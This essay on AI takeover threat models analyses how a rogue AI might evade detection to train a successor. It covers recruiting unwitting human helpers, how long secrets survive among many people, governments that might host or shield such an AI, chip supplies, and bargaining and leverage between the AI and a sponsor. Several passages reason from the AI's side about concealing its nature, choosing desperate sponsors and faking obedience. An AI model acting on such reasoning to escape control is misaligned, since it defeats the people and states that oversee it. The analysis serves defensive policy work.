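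Every one of these schemes outlasted a 100-day training run. The shortest lasted nearly four times as long, and these are the schemes that failed. But the Wang case is a weaker parallel than the others, because it involved an old friendship of a kind a rogue AI can't use. The US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* says that Kejia Wang went to China twice in 2023 to meet the organisers, one of whom was a former classmate he knew to be North Korean.

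The FBI ended Knoot's scheme with a search of his home, and it searched eight places in three states in the Wang case. In September 2026 it raided more than 40 laptop farms in Texas and seized nearly 200 devices. It warned the helpers there instead of arresting them, partly to break up the network quickly without waiting for prosecutors to prepare charges. Putting speed first would also make sense against a rogue AI, because a conviction two years later would come too late to stop a training run.

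Most helpers probably remain free. CrowdStrike found about two new cases a day in September 2026. The US Treasury put the schemes' income in 2024 at nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie, a law firm. About 140 schemes like Chapman's, or about 600 like the Wangs', would earn that much in a year. Some of the money came from jobs outside the United States, so the number of American schemes is smaller. But by May 2026 the Justice Department had counted only eight sentencings of laptop farmers in five months.

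An AI could also buy from the suppliers who already serve this trade, who have little reason to check whether a customer is human. Oleksandr Didenko of Kyiv got five years in prison for selling stolen American identities that North Korean workers used at 40 companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

Money mules are a much larger group of remotely hired helpers. They pass stolen money through their own bank accounts for a commission, often without realising it is stolen, according to Europol, the EU's police agency, in The Brussels Times' *Worldwide crackdown on money laundering ‘mules’*. Police forces and banks in more than 20 countries run a joint operation against them for a few months each year. In 2023 it identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests, as the European Banking Federation's *Paper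 trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* reports. The 2021 round identified 18,351 mules and led to 1,803 arrests, so both years had roughly one arrest for every ten mules identified.

Banks can find many money mules because they see the payments and share what they know with the police. A rogue AI's helpers would also have to move money, so the same system might catch them if the money were stolen. If the AI had earned the money through ordinary online work, the payments would look like those of any small company that rents a lot of computing power.

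People also do violent jobs for employers they have never met. Russian handlers have used messaging apps to hire people in Europe for arson and other sabotage. In October 2025 a British court sentenced Dylan Earl to 17 years in prison for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that held goods for Ukraine, after he had made contact with the Wagner mercenary group on Telegram. If people will risk prison for an online contact, finding someone to sign a data-centre lease should be easier. The lease is also less likely to attract the police, because a training run leaves no fire damage to investigate and has no obvious victim to report it.

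### How long a secret can last

Each person who knows about a plan might tell someone. If each of n participants reports it with probability p in any year, and they decide independently, then over T years:

chance that nobody reports = (1 − p)^(n × T)

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing a secret each year, the chance that it stays secret for two years is about 67 percent with 20 people (0.99^40) and about 2 percent with 200 people (0.99^400).

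| People who know | 100 days, p = 1% | 100 days, p = 5% | 2 years, p = 1% | 2 years, p = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 99% | 93% | 90% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 75% | 67% | 13% |
| 200 | 58% | 6% | 2% | Practically 0 |

The number of people and the length of time matter equally, because the formula multiplies them. At p = 1 percent, the chance of keeping the secret falls to one half after 69 person-years, such as 69 people for one year or 20 people for about three and a half. A single 100-day run with a small staff is therefore likely to stay secret even if the staff are fairly talkative. Years of trials at a large site are much harder to hide, so an AI that needs many attempts to align its successor gives its helpers more time to report it.

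Nobody knows the value of p. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated it in 2016 from three real conspiracies that came to light, including the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, and got about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 people would have a 99.8 percent chance of keeping a secret for two years. But he counted very large groups, many of whose members may have known little. The Wang case is too small to determine p either. Six American helpers over nearly four years amount to at most 23 person-years. The chance that none of them would report in that time is about 80 percent if p is 1 percent, and about 30 percent if p is 5 percent.

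The formula also leaves out helpers who don't know the secret but may discover it. If an AI deceives all its helpers, n is zero and the formula gives no chance of exposure. Suppose 200 people work at a site without knowing what it is for. Each has a 2 percent chance per year of discovering the truth, and half of those who discover it report it. Each person then has a 1 percent chance per year of reporting the site, the same as for 200 knowing participants, so the site again has only a 2 percent chance of lasting two years. If the yearly chance of discovery is 0.1 percent, the site has an 82 percent chance. Deception helps the AI only as long as the cover story is convincing, and people who learn they were tricked may be more willing to report than people who joined knowingly.

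The weakest assumption is that helpers act independently. Friends who recruit one another, or members of a group with a shared belief, tend to be loyal or disloyal together. Suppose there is an even chance that all 200 members of a group are completely loyal, and that otherwise each has a 2 percent chance of reporting the AI each year. The average chance that a member reports it is still 1 percent a year, but the group's chance of keeping the secret for two years rises from 2 percent to about 50 percent. A small movement of people who admire the AI is therefore more dangerous than the same number of hired helpers, even if it is harder to assemble. Shared loyalty can also collapse suddenly, for instance after news that another rogue AI has killed people.

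A government that punishes reporting lowers p, and it can also make a report useless. If the police protect the project, a technician's report to them won't stop it. In that case, the relevant probability is that a report reaches someone abroad who can act on it.

### Getting helpers to report

Raising p from 1 to 5 percent reduces secrecy about as much as giving the AI five times as many helpers. Rewards are the most direct way to try to raise p. The US State Department already offers up to $5 million for information on the finances of eight fugitives from the Wang case and one suspected IT worker. The maximum is more than 50 times what Prince earned in four years, and a rogue AI would struggle to outbid it for every helper.

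Many reward schemes pay whistleblowers a share of the fine. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in large cases, and the Senate's chip-smuggling bill takes the same approach. A front company has little money to pay a fine, so a reward for exposing a rogue AI would need to be a fixed sum from public money.

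Money won't be enough to get helpers who have already broken the law to come forward. Someone who has signed false papers for a year may suspect something terrible and still keep quiet, because reporting it means confessing. Competition authorities deal with this by promising immunity to the first company that reveals a price-fixing cartel. The same offer would suit an AI's helpers well, because each would know that any of the others could report first and that only the first would escape prosecution.

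Human helpers may also be afraid to come forward. The FBI has reported death threats against managers and their families after companies fired North Korean workers. A rogue AI could make threats too, and it might have a lot of compromising material about people it had been talking to for months. A helper deciding whether to come forward would want to arrange anonymity, and possibly police protection, before giving any details.

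Existing whistleblower protections mostly don't cover the people a rogue AI might pay, deceive or persuade. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which could help if a rogue AI were working inside one of those companies. It does not cover a technician at a small data centre or the nominal director of a front company. A law aimed at rogue AI would have to protect anyone who reports suspicious use of a large amount of compute, including contractors and people who report in good faith but turn out to be wrong.

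Many tips will be wrong. A building with a strange electricity bill is more likely to hold a cryptocurrency mine than a rogue AI's successor, and a large reward will attract people who report every such building they see. Investigators could handle more of these tips if they could check them against a register of chips or a list of declared training runs. They would also have to act quickly, because a report on day 90 of a 100-day run is useful only if someone visits the site within ten days. Even if each of 20 people who know about the run has a 5 percent chance per year of reporting it, there is a 75 percent chance that nobody does so before it ends.

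A reward and a telephone number would not make it worth the risk for someone to report a project they work for if a government protects it. The whistleblower would also need a secure way to contact another country and a visa for their family.

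## States that host, sponsor or shield a rogue AI

A government can protect a rogue AI's project against far more than whistleblowers, because it controls the police, the border and often the electricity supply, and no foreign court can make it open a building. How much the government helps the AI depends on what it knows and is willing to do.

| Role | What the government does | What might end it |
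| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware host | Doesn't monitor training runs, so it doesn't know that one on its territory belongs to a rogue AI | A warning from abroad, or a report from a worker or an electricity company |
| Sponsor | Knowingly supplies compute, money or protection, perhaps believing that it commands the AI | Fear of the AI, or costs imposed by other states |
| Shield | Learns about the run and refuses to stop it or let anyone else do so | Pressure, or evidence from a source it trusts |

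A state that unknowingly hosts a rogue AI can end up shielding it. Suppose the United States tells a hostile government that a data centre in that country is training a rogue AI's successor. The government may keep inspectors out because it sees the accusation as a pretext for spying, or because it runs military work in the same building. In either case, the AI is as safe as if the government supported it.

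A government could also provide resources to an AI without realising that the AI is rogue. Its intelligence service might believe it had stolen a model from an American laboratory, when the model had arranged its own theft. The government would then house, power and guard the AI as a valuable weapon.

### What a state has that a company lacks

A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 4 megawatts, as much as many factories use, but the largest runs of 2026 may need several hundred megawatts. A company has to request that much power from a utility and explain what it is for, but a government can order a state-owned utility to supply the site and keep the figures secret. Malaysia's plan to collect data on chip imports and electricity use would expose a negligent company, but it wouldn't help if the sponsor were the government collecting the data.

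A government can also provide legal cover by exempting the site from its reporting rules, classifying the work, and giving the AI's representatives genuine official papers. The AI then no longer has to find a company director online and rely on nobody examining the arrangement closely.

If the country makes its own chips, the project doesn't need an export licence or a smuggler. The chips never cross a border, so foreign customs officers have no record of them, and American rules on location verification don't apply.

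A state can protect a rogue AI from seizure in a way that no company can. Police may not operate in another country without its consent, so other governments can only turn to persuasion, sanctions, sabotage or force.

All this gives the AI time to train a successor. Ten successive attempts could take nearly three years, and a front company would struggle to avoid suspicion for that long, but many government programmes last for decades. A sponsor would also largely remove the conflict between hiding and training described in *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, because the AI would only need to hide from foreigners.

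### Why some government might accept

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman described a possible deal between an escaped AI and a country. In his scenario, the great powers distrust one another and race to build better AI, and countries that fall behind fear becoming helpless against those ahead. The AI's weights contain the leaders' most valuable technology, so it can offer a lagging country a way to catch up in return for servers, infrastructure and workers. Shulman names North Korea, China and Russia as possible partners.

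He accepts that neither side would have much reason to trust the other. The AI could partly reduce this problem by first providing things whose benefits the government could check immediately. It could also argue that refusing wouldn't remove the danger, since the leading powers would carry on and another government might take the deal.

Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he thought an AI might trick a government by posing as a criminal gang in need of servers. Shulman replied, "One might hope that," but said the AI could argue that it never agreed to live under human government, bears humanity no ill will and will treat its partners well afterwards. He compared the AI to the conquistadors in Mexico, who were few but attracted local groups that hated the Aztec empire. Those groups made up most of the army that overthrew the empire,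 and the Spanish later subjugated them too.

Part of Shulman's argument assumes an AI much more powerful than one that still needs a successor. His AI can also threaten whole populations and individual leaders, and it negotiates better than any human. An AI that can't yet do these things has to rely on what it can offer. A government would find a deal with this weaker AI less attractive, but also less frightening, because the AI seems controllable.

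Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in 2022, made a related argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He says that AIs hostile to humans would need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Otherwise people could switch them off by attacking the few places where most servers are. Human allies could rent or buy the property, so on paper it would belong to people and the authorities might not see the danger.

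States play only a small part in Karnofsky's argument. He mentions that AIs could defend a headquarters by making a deal with a government or by using military equipment they already operate. He expects the headquarters to become harder to attack as it gains allies and weapons, just as countries today hesitate to attack many fairly small states. Outsiders might see the AIs gathering resources but not know how serious the threat was, and a government could use that uncertainty to justify doing nothing.

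Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AIs working together, each about as capable as a person. A single AI that needs 2,900 chips for 100 days could operate with much less protection, and the government might never have to defend the site by force.

Competition between states makes both arguments more plausible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. A cautious government that refuses the AI could therefore become weaker than a reckless neighbour.

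### Why a government might refuse

The country that hosts a rogue AI is the first exposed to it. The AI would run on servers there, officials would depend on its advice, and it would probably have access to the country's networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI bent on preserving itself would probably keep a deal with humans only until it could take over. Rulers today can learn about this danger from the history of the conquistadors' allies, who recognized it too late.

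Other states could also punish the host. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten, because its motives would differ from those of the states and people that defence planners are used to. But its opponents could threaten a government that sponsored it, because a government has territory and trade to lose and leaders who want to stay alive.

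Rulers also tend to distrust powerful subordinates, especially rulers who came to power by betraying their own superiors. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could take over a dictatorship more easily than a democracy. Even an AI that had learned to manipulate an American president might face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. A dictator has good reason to fear such an AI, but if it succeeds in manipulating him, few people can overrule him.

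*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses game theory to argue that states should prefer not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The United States and China would both be better off if neither built it, provided that building it carries a real chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. The paper calls this a trust dilemma. The two stable outcomes are that both states hold back or both go ahead, because each does what it expects the other to do.

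Sponsoring a rogue AI would be at least as dangerous as building one's own, so the same reasoning should apply. It also explains why the AI's most persuasive argument may be that somebody else will accept its offer. A government that would join a general refusal might still take the deal if it believed a rival was about to.

### Three beliefs that decide the answer

A simple model shows why one ruler might accept an offer that another would refuse. Suppose a ruler cares only about staying in power:

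chance of staying in power with the AI = chance of keeping control of it × chance that other states don't remove the ruler

To use invented numbers, if the ruler puts these at 70 and 80 percent, the chance of staying in power with the AI is 56 percent. A secure ruler with a 90 percent chance without the AI should refuse it, while one who is losing a war and has only a 40 percent chance without it should accept. The second ruler's choice resembles what political scientists call "gambling for resurrection", in which leaders who are about to lose everything start or prolong a war.

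A country's lag in AI therefore matters mainly to the extent that it makes the ruler feel threatened, and a country can be far behind and still quite safe. Open-weight models also make a rogue AI's help less valuable, because any government can download a capable model. The rogue AI can offer only the abilities that the best free model lacks, and if those are few, even a desperate ruler gains little from a deal.

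The model also assumes that the ruler knows the AI is rogue. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that an AI weaker than the humans around it has good reason to hide its goals and fake obedience. A government that thinks it has stolen an ordinary AI model, or that foreign scientists have defected with one, might put its chance of keeping control at 99 percent. It would then have little reason to refuse the AI unless it feared that other states would respond.

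Finally, the answer depends on whether the ruler believes the AI can be switched off. A government may feel safer with an AI in its own data centre than a company would with one in the cloud, because soldiers guarding the building can cut the power. But cutting the power doesn't delete copies elsewhere, and it would harm the state once the army or the economy depends on the AI. In Shulman's version of the deal, the AI asks for server farms that it controls. A sensible ruler would refuse, and an AI eager for chips might drop the condition. Whether the AI could then trust the ruler with its successor is a separate problem.

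The ruler acts on beliefs that can be wrong. If the true chance of keeping control were 20 percent, the ruler in the example would have only a 16 percent chance of staying in power with the AI, compared with 40 percent without it. The deal would be a terrible mistake even for a ruler in that position. The argument that a host would be acting against its own interests therefore shows that governments should refuse, but some may still accept.

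### Governments that tolerated cybercriminals

No government is known to have sponsored a rogue AI. The closest well-documented comparison may be governments that have let criminals in their territory attack foreigners, sometimes for years.

Russia has long tolerated ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Several groups wrote their software to avoid computers in Russia and neighbouring countries, so the harm fell elsewhere. In July 2021 one of them, REvil, attacked up to 1,500 businesses through the software company Kaseya. President Biden had pressed President Putin about ransomware at a summit in June, and he did so again by phone a week after the Kaseya attack.

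On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided the homes of 14 REvil members at America's request. That was 196 days after the Kaseya attack, almost long enough for two 100-day training runs. Six weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and in April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the two countries' channel for discussing cybercrime. Russian courts sentenced eight members, four of whom were released in June 2025 because of the time they had already spent in custody.

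The REvil case shows that Russia could act when it wanted to. Its tolerance ended briefly when the American president made the issue a priority and Russia had something to gain from better relations. That probably wouldn't have happened during a war.

A second comparison is with bulletproof hosts, which are hosting companies that ignore foreign legal requests. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company whose customers included the ransomware group LockBit. Russia took no known action against Zservers, but Dutch police were able to take 127 of its servers offline the day after the sanctions because the servers were in Amsterdam. The location of a rogue AI's chips would likewise matter more than the nationality of the company renting them out.

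A host government can be slow even when it wants to act. CyberBunker, another such company, ran its servers from a former military bunker in western Germany. Police investigated it for nearly five years before raiding it in September 2019. A court convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation, but acquitted them of helping with their customers' crimes because prosecutors hadn't shown that the defendants knew of specific ones. A government that was unknowingly hosting a rogue AI and waited for this kind of proof would be far too late to stop a training run.

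Pressure from a powerful neighbour can work faster. In Kokang, a part of Myanmar on the Chinese border, criminal gangs ran online scams from guarded compounds, protected by a militia allied with the country's military government. Many of the victims were Chinese, and China began a crackdown in September 2023. By late November, it said that authorities in Myanmar had handed over 31,000 suspects. Rebels who had promised to destroy the compounds captured the area in January 2024. Other compounds in the region kept operating, especially further from China.

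These governments allowed crimes that mostly hurt other people. A rogue AI would endanger its host too, which should make it less welcome than a ransomware gang. But it could offer the government far more than a gang can.

The Taliban are a more extreme case of a government shielding a dangerous guest. The United Nations demanded in 1999 that they hand over Osama bin Laden, and imposed sanctions when they didn't. They still refused after the attacks of September 2001, and lost their last major city two months after the American bombing began. A regime can evidently act against its own interest in survival because of pride, loyalty and a poor estimate of the danger.

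### Which states have enough chips

A willing government without hardware is of little use to the AI. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025 and the world about 22 million. The table compares these figures with the computing power some other countries could use, again assuming 40 percent utilisation.

| Country | Compute | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) |
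| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | About 1.5 million H100e at a single site, Colossus 2 | 5 × 10^27 |
| China | About 2 million H100e across the whole country at the end of 2025 | 7 × 10^27, if all of it could work as one cluster |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | About 87,500 H100e each, from US approvals in November 2025 | 3 × 10^26 each |
| Russia | About 8,900 H100-class chips, from one reported supply route in 2024 | 3 × 10^25 |

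The figure for China is an upper limit that nobody could reach in practice, because companies own the chips and keep them in many places. The Gulf figures count only the chips that the US government allowed one company in each country to buy at that time. Each company could buy 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to US security and reporting requirements. The actual totals may be higher now.

The Russian figure comes from a Bloomberg report that an Indian drug company shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months of 2024. At eight chips each, that is about 8,900 chips. This route alone could supply enough chips for three training runs of 10^25 FLOP at once, or for one run of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 months. North Korea has no publicly known cluster of that size.

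China is also the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best chips, and South Korean and American companies make most of the fast memory they need. The United States and its allies can cut off new supplies to any government that depends on this chain, but the chips it already has will keep working.

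Huawei's 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026 would be worth roughly 190,000 to 460,000 H100e if each had between a third and four fifths of an H100's peak speed. That is more than the 145,000 needed to match Grok 4, though software and connections between chips would lower the real figure. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it builds its own chips, and is "probably many years behind". Such a lag would matter much less to a rogue AI trying to complete one large training run than it would in a race with American companies.

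A government can seize chips that belong to somebody else, so ownership can be a misleading guide to which states could supply a rogue AI with compute. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100e abroad, and the governments of the host countries could take over the buildings that hold them. Those governments would probably lose foreign investors and access to new chips, but one that had decided to sponsor a rogue AI might accept that.

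The more states that can host a frontier run, the more likely it is that at least one will agree to. If four governments could host one, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agreed would be 19 percent. With 40 such governments, it would be 87 percent. Most governments could afford the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which cost about $145 million at the smuggler's price.

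Those chances wouldn't be independent. Governments see much of the same evidence, and a public disaster caused by a rogue AI would make all of them more cautious. Asking is also risky for the AI, since every government that refuses learns that it exists and can warn the others. An AI that expects most governments to refuse would do better to approach one or two that seem desperate, or to conceal what it is.

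The United States and China are the states best able to host a frontier run, but they probably have the least reason to make a deal with a rogue AI because they have strong AI companies of their own. However, a model from one of their own laboratories could go rogue while the government still believed it was obedient, and the government would then protect it as a national asset.

### The US–China dialogue

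The United States and China could make it much harder for a rogue AI to find a sponsor if each were confident that the other would refuse to sponsor it. They have begun to talk about related risks. Berkowitz (2026) reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.) The two presidents also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to incidents.

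Before the September summit, Bessent said Washington and Beijing had discussed AI agents that behave uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). A rogue AI fits the first description and arguably the second. But the White House document did not say which agencies would run the channel or what kinds of incident it was for.

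By mid-November the plan was only a little clearer. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

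Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

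Bessent's reported remarks on 20 November covered military decisions and chip exports but not the incident channel, which still seems to be agreed only in principle. The presidents' next chance to settle the details is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they are expected to meet again, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

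Even a working US-China incident channel might not cover a rogue AI's training run. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A rogue AI could rent chips legally and train quietly without doing either of these things. The two governments would have to extend the channel to suspicious training runs, and probably also to offers from an AI looking for a sponsor.

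Triolo adds that each country would first need rules that make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An honest warning about a rogue AI might reveal how a government had detected it, or that the government's own laboratory had lost control of it.

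Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that the US-China relationship now allows. China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. But he expects the talks to help each side understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. That would be useful if a rogue AI ever told either government that the other was about to accept its offer.

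## Whether a rogue AI could trust its sponsor with the training

A sponsor that accepts a rogue AI's offer also gains power over the AI. The AI's successor would exist as files on the sponsor's machines, and whoever runs the machines can copy, inspect or alter those files, or stop the training run. A government that fears its rivals enough to take such a deal will probably be nervous about the AI too and want to use at least some of these powers.

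The easiest way for a sponsor to secretly test the successor's loyalty is to copy it. Developers routinely save a model's weights during training to recover from crashes, and a sponsor could move a saved version to a system the rogue AI can't reach. The sponsor could then put the copy in invented situations where its interests conflict with the rogue AI's, and see which side the copy takes. A capable successor might recognise some of these as tests, but the sponsor could run thousands of them, and the rogue AI might never find out.

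A sponsor may need only a short round of further training to alter the successor after the AI has finished training it. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, took models that had learned to give harmful answers in one narrow area and trained them on ordinary prompts with a well-behaved model as the teacher. Harmful answers fell close to their original level. This was probably easier than what a sponsor would attempt, because the models' extensive earlier safety training made good behaviour easier to restore, whereas a sponsor would have to instil loyalty to itself. But even a clumsy attempt could damage the goals the AI had trained into the successor without replacing them with the sponsor's.

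A sponsor could also stop the run when it is nearly finished and demand better terms.

### Two uncertainties

Even with its own hardware, a rogue AI would not know whether its methods could pass on its goals, for the reasons Salib gives. With a sponsor, it also would not know whether the sponsor would leave the successor alone. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 0.5 to its methods working and 0.5 to the sponsor not interfering. If the two are independent, the chance of a successor that fully shares its goals is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

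Whether 0.25 is good enough depends on what else the AI would accept. In the table, full success is worth 1 and a partly successful successor is worth 0.4, which is an invented figure.

| Method works? | Sponsor interferes? | Chance | Value if only full success counts | Value if partial success counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0 | 0.4 |
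| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 0.25 | 0.45 |

If the AI expects a value of 0.4 from staying as it is, it should train only if partial success counts. If it expects someone to find it and shut it down within months, staying as it is may be worth only 0.05, and it should train even if only full success counts. This holds even if a failed successor becomes a rival and is therefore worse than nothing. If each of the three failures has a value of −0.2, training is still worth 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10, which is more than 0.05.

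For an AI that wants full success and loses nothing by failing, the least trust it needs in its sponsor is:

value of not training ÷ chance that the method works

Suppose a training method works half the time, and success is worth 1 to the AI and failure 0. If not training is worth 0.4, the AI needs to be 80 percent sure that it can trust the sponsor before training is worthwhile. If not training is worth only 0.05, it needs to be just 10 percent sure. The sponsor's power over the successor therefore deters an AI that expects to do well without training, but hardly affects one that expects to do badly.

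More trials could make the training method more likely to work, but the AI would learn little from them about whether it can trust its sponsor, which has good reason to behave well until the final run. If ten attempts raised the chance that the method works to 0.9 and the chance that the sponsor is trustworthy stayed at 0.5, the chance of full success would rise to 0.45, and no number of further attempts could raise it above 0.5.

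The two chances may not be independent either. A sponsor that tests the successor for loyalty to the AI will find it mainly when the method has worked. If the sponsor catches and alters 80 percent of the successors on which the method worked, the chance of full success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. A careful sponsor is therefore a bigger obstacle than the simple example suggests.

### An AI that declares itself

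An AI that tells a government what it is can negotiate openly over chips, tests and control of the resulting model. But neither side can easily bind itself to the agreement. The small literature on deals between humans and misaligned AIs is mostly about developers bargaining with a model they still control. The same difficulties would arise between a rogue AI and its sponsor, and some would be worse.

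Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AIs that hide their real goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking over. It uses three explanations for war from the political scientist James Fearon: each side has private information, some things are hard to divide, and promises may not be kept. It treats the last as the main obstacle to a deal, because an AI may reasonably doubt that humans will ever keep their side of it.

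Training a successor makes it harder for a rogue AI to trust its sponsor, because it changes which of them is stronger. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) starts from a result in the theory of conflict that a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the other party may prefer to act while it still can. The sponsor can destroy the whole project by cutting the power before the training run ends, but not after the finished successor has copied itself elsewhere. The best time for the sponsor to alter the successor is just before the AI gets the finished version, and the AI can work this out in advance.

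Mohseni's model gives a rough idea of how long a bargain could last. If AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, humans need only a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about humans and they can't hurt it, a bargain can benefit both sides only while the AI would produce less than four fifths as much alone as it does with human help. (This assumes that a fifth of resources is also enough to maintain the labour and infrastructure the AI relies on.) Once the AI needs no help, such a bargain is possible only if humans can inflict losses on it greater than a fifth of its full output. In the model, humanity is a single party, so the result applies to one government only by analogy. Still, a sponsor that expects the AI's successor to become independent has good reason not to let the AI finish that successor as planned.

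The AI could reassure the sponsor by agreeing that the successor will run only in guarded buildings with a switch the sponsor controls. But this arrangement would also let the sponsor alter the successor at any time. Any measure that protects the sponsor from the AI seems to increase the risk the sponsor poses to the AI.

Researchers have suggested ways to make human promises to AIs more believable. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees hold money for the AI, so that it doesn't have to rely on the developer alone. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme in which an AI works safely for a fixed term and humans pay it later, once they have verified that it complied. Both depend on institutions that can enforce the promise to pay. A dictatorship has no such institutions, since the trustees and the judges answer to the ruler.

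The forum essay *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* favors payments that are quick, that the AI can verify and that humans can't take back. Money or immediate use of chips could qualify. A successor AI would not qualify while it stays in the sponsor's building, because the sponsor can still take it back.

The two sides could split the deal into stages, with the AI handing over some technology each month in return for more chips. This works while each still needs the other. But if the sponsor can turn the finished successor into an obedient and more capable AI, it no longer needs the original, and the original's threat to end the deal no longer deters the sponsor when the original most needs it to.

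A government has one advantage over a company as a partner. A reader of the taxonomy objected that individual technology companies lack the authority to negotiate for their country, let alone humanity. A ruler can grant land, legal status and police protection, but the ruler's successor can withdraw them all, and no court can force either of them to keep the deal.

The AI would also struggle to check what its sponsor told it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI is badly placed to judge humans' promises because they have so much control over its situation. According to the taxonomy, developers can implant plausible false beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents. The sponsor could do this to a copy of the rogue AI on its own servers. A copy elsewhere would be safer, but it couldn't see what happened to the successor at the sponsor's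 site.

That outside copy could threaten, for example, to expose the deal to the sponsor's enemies if the sponsor interferes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as credible when others believe that the actor will follow through, and warns that AI systems able to make such commitments could use them for extortion and brinkmanship. But the AI may not be able to tell that the sponsor has altered the successor, and exposing the deal would probably lead other governments to act against the AI as well.

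Other humans could compete for the AI's cooperation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* gives the argument that an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover, but not sure of winning, might cooperate if it had the option. The taxonomy mentions a sanctuary for AIs that have escaped laboratories and would rather retire on an allowance than take over. In the earlier example, an AI that cared only about full success would turn the sponsor down if a believable offer of this kind raised the value of not training from 0.05 to 0.3. The main difficulty is making the offer believable, and a generous sanctuary might encourage other AIs to escape.

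### An AI that hides what it is

An AI that poses as an ordinary developer does not have to bargain with a sponsor. A cloud company that thinks it is serving a start-up has no motive to change the start-up's model, and may never look at it. If the chance that the company leaves the successor alone is 0.95, the AI's overall chance of success with the same method is 0.475, almost as high as with its own hardware. However, a customer check or a talkative helper could expose the AI.

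A government might wrongly believe that it has stolen or built an obedient model, and give the AI a job in its own laboratory writing training code or grading the next model's answers. The laboratory will test and retrain the next model for its own purposes, and may remove any goals the AI has trained into it without suspecting they were there.

Redwood Research doubts that secretly aligning a successor from inside a laboratory is generally a good option for an AI. The laboratory failed to align the AI, so it isn't clear why the AI should do better, especially while working covertly and with less feedback. The AI may also not have had time to work out what it values. It could make the successor loyal to itself and leave the details for later, but that might be hard to do unnoticed. If the attempt fails, the successor won't share the AI's goals and will have no reason to keep its secret.

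An AI that declares itself to governments reveals its existence even to those that refuse to sponsor it. Redwood Research similarly points out that developers can keep what they learn from negotiating with an AI, while the AI by default forgets that the negotiation took place. A rogue AI that keeps its own records would be less likely to forget, but it couldn't take back what it had revealed.

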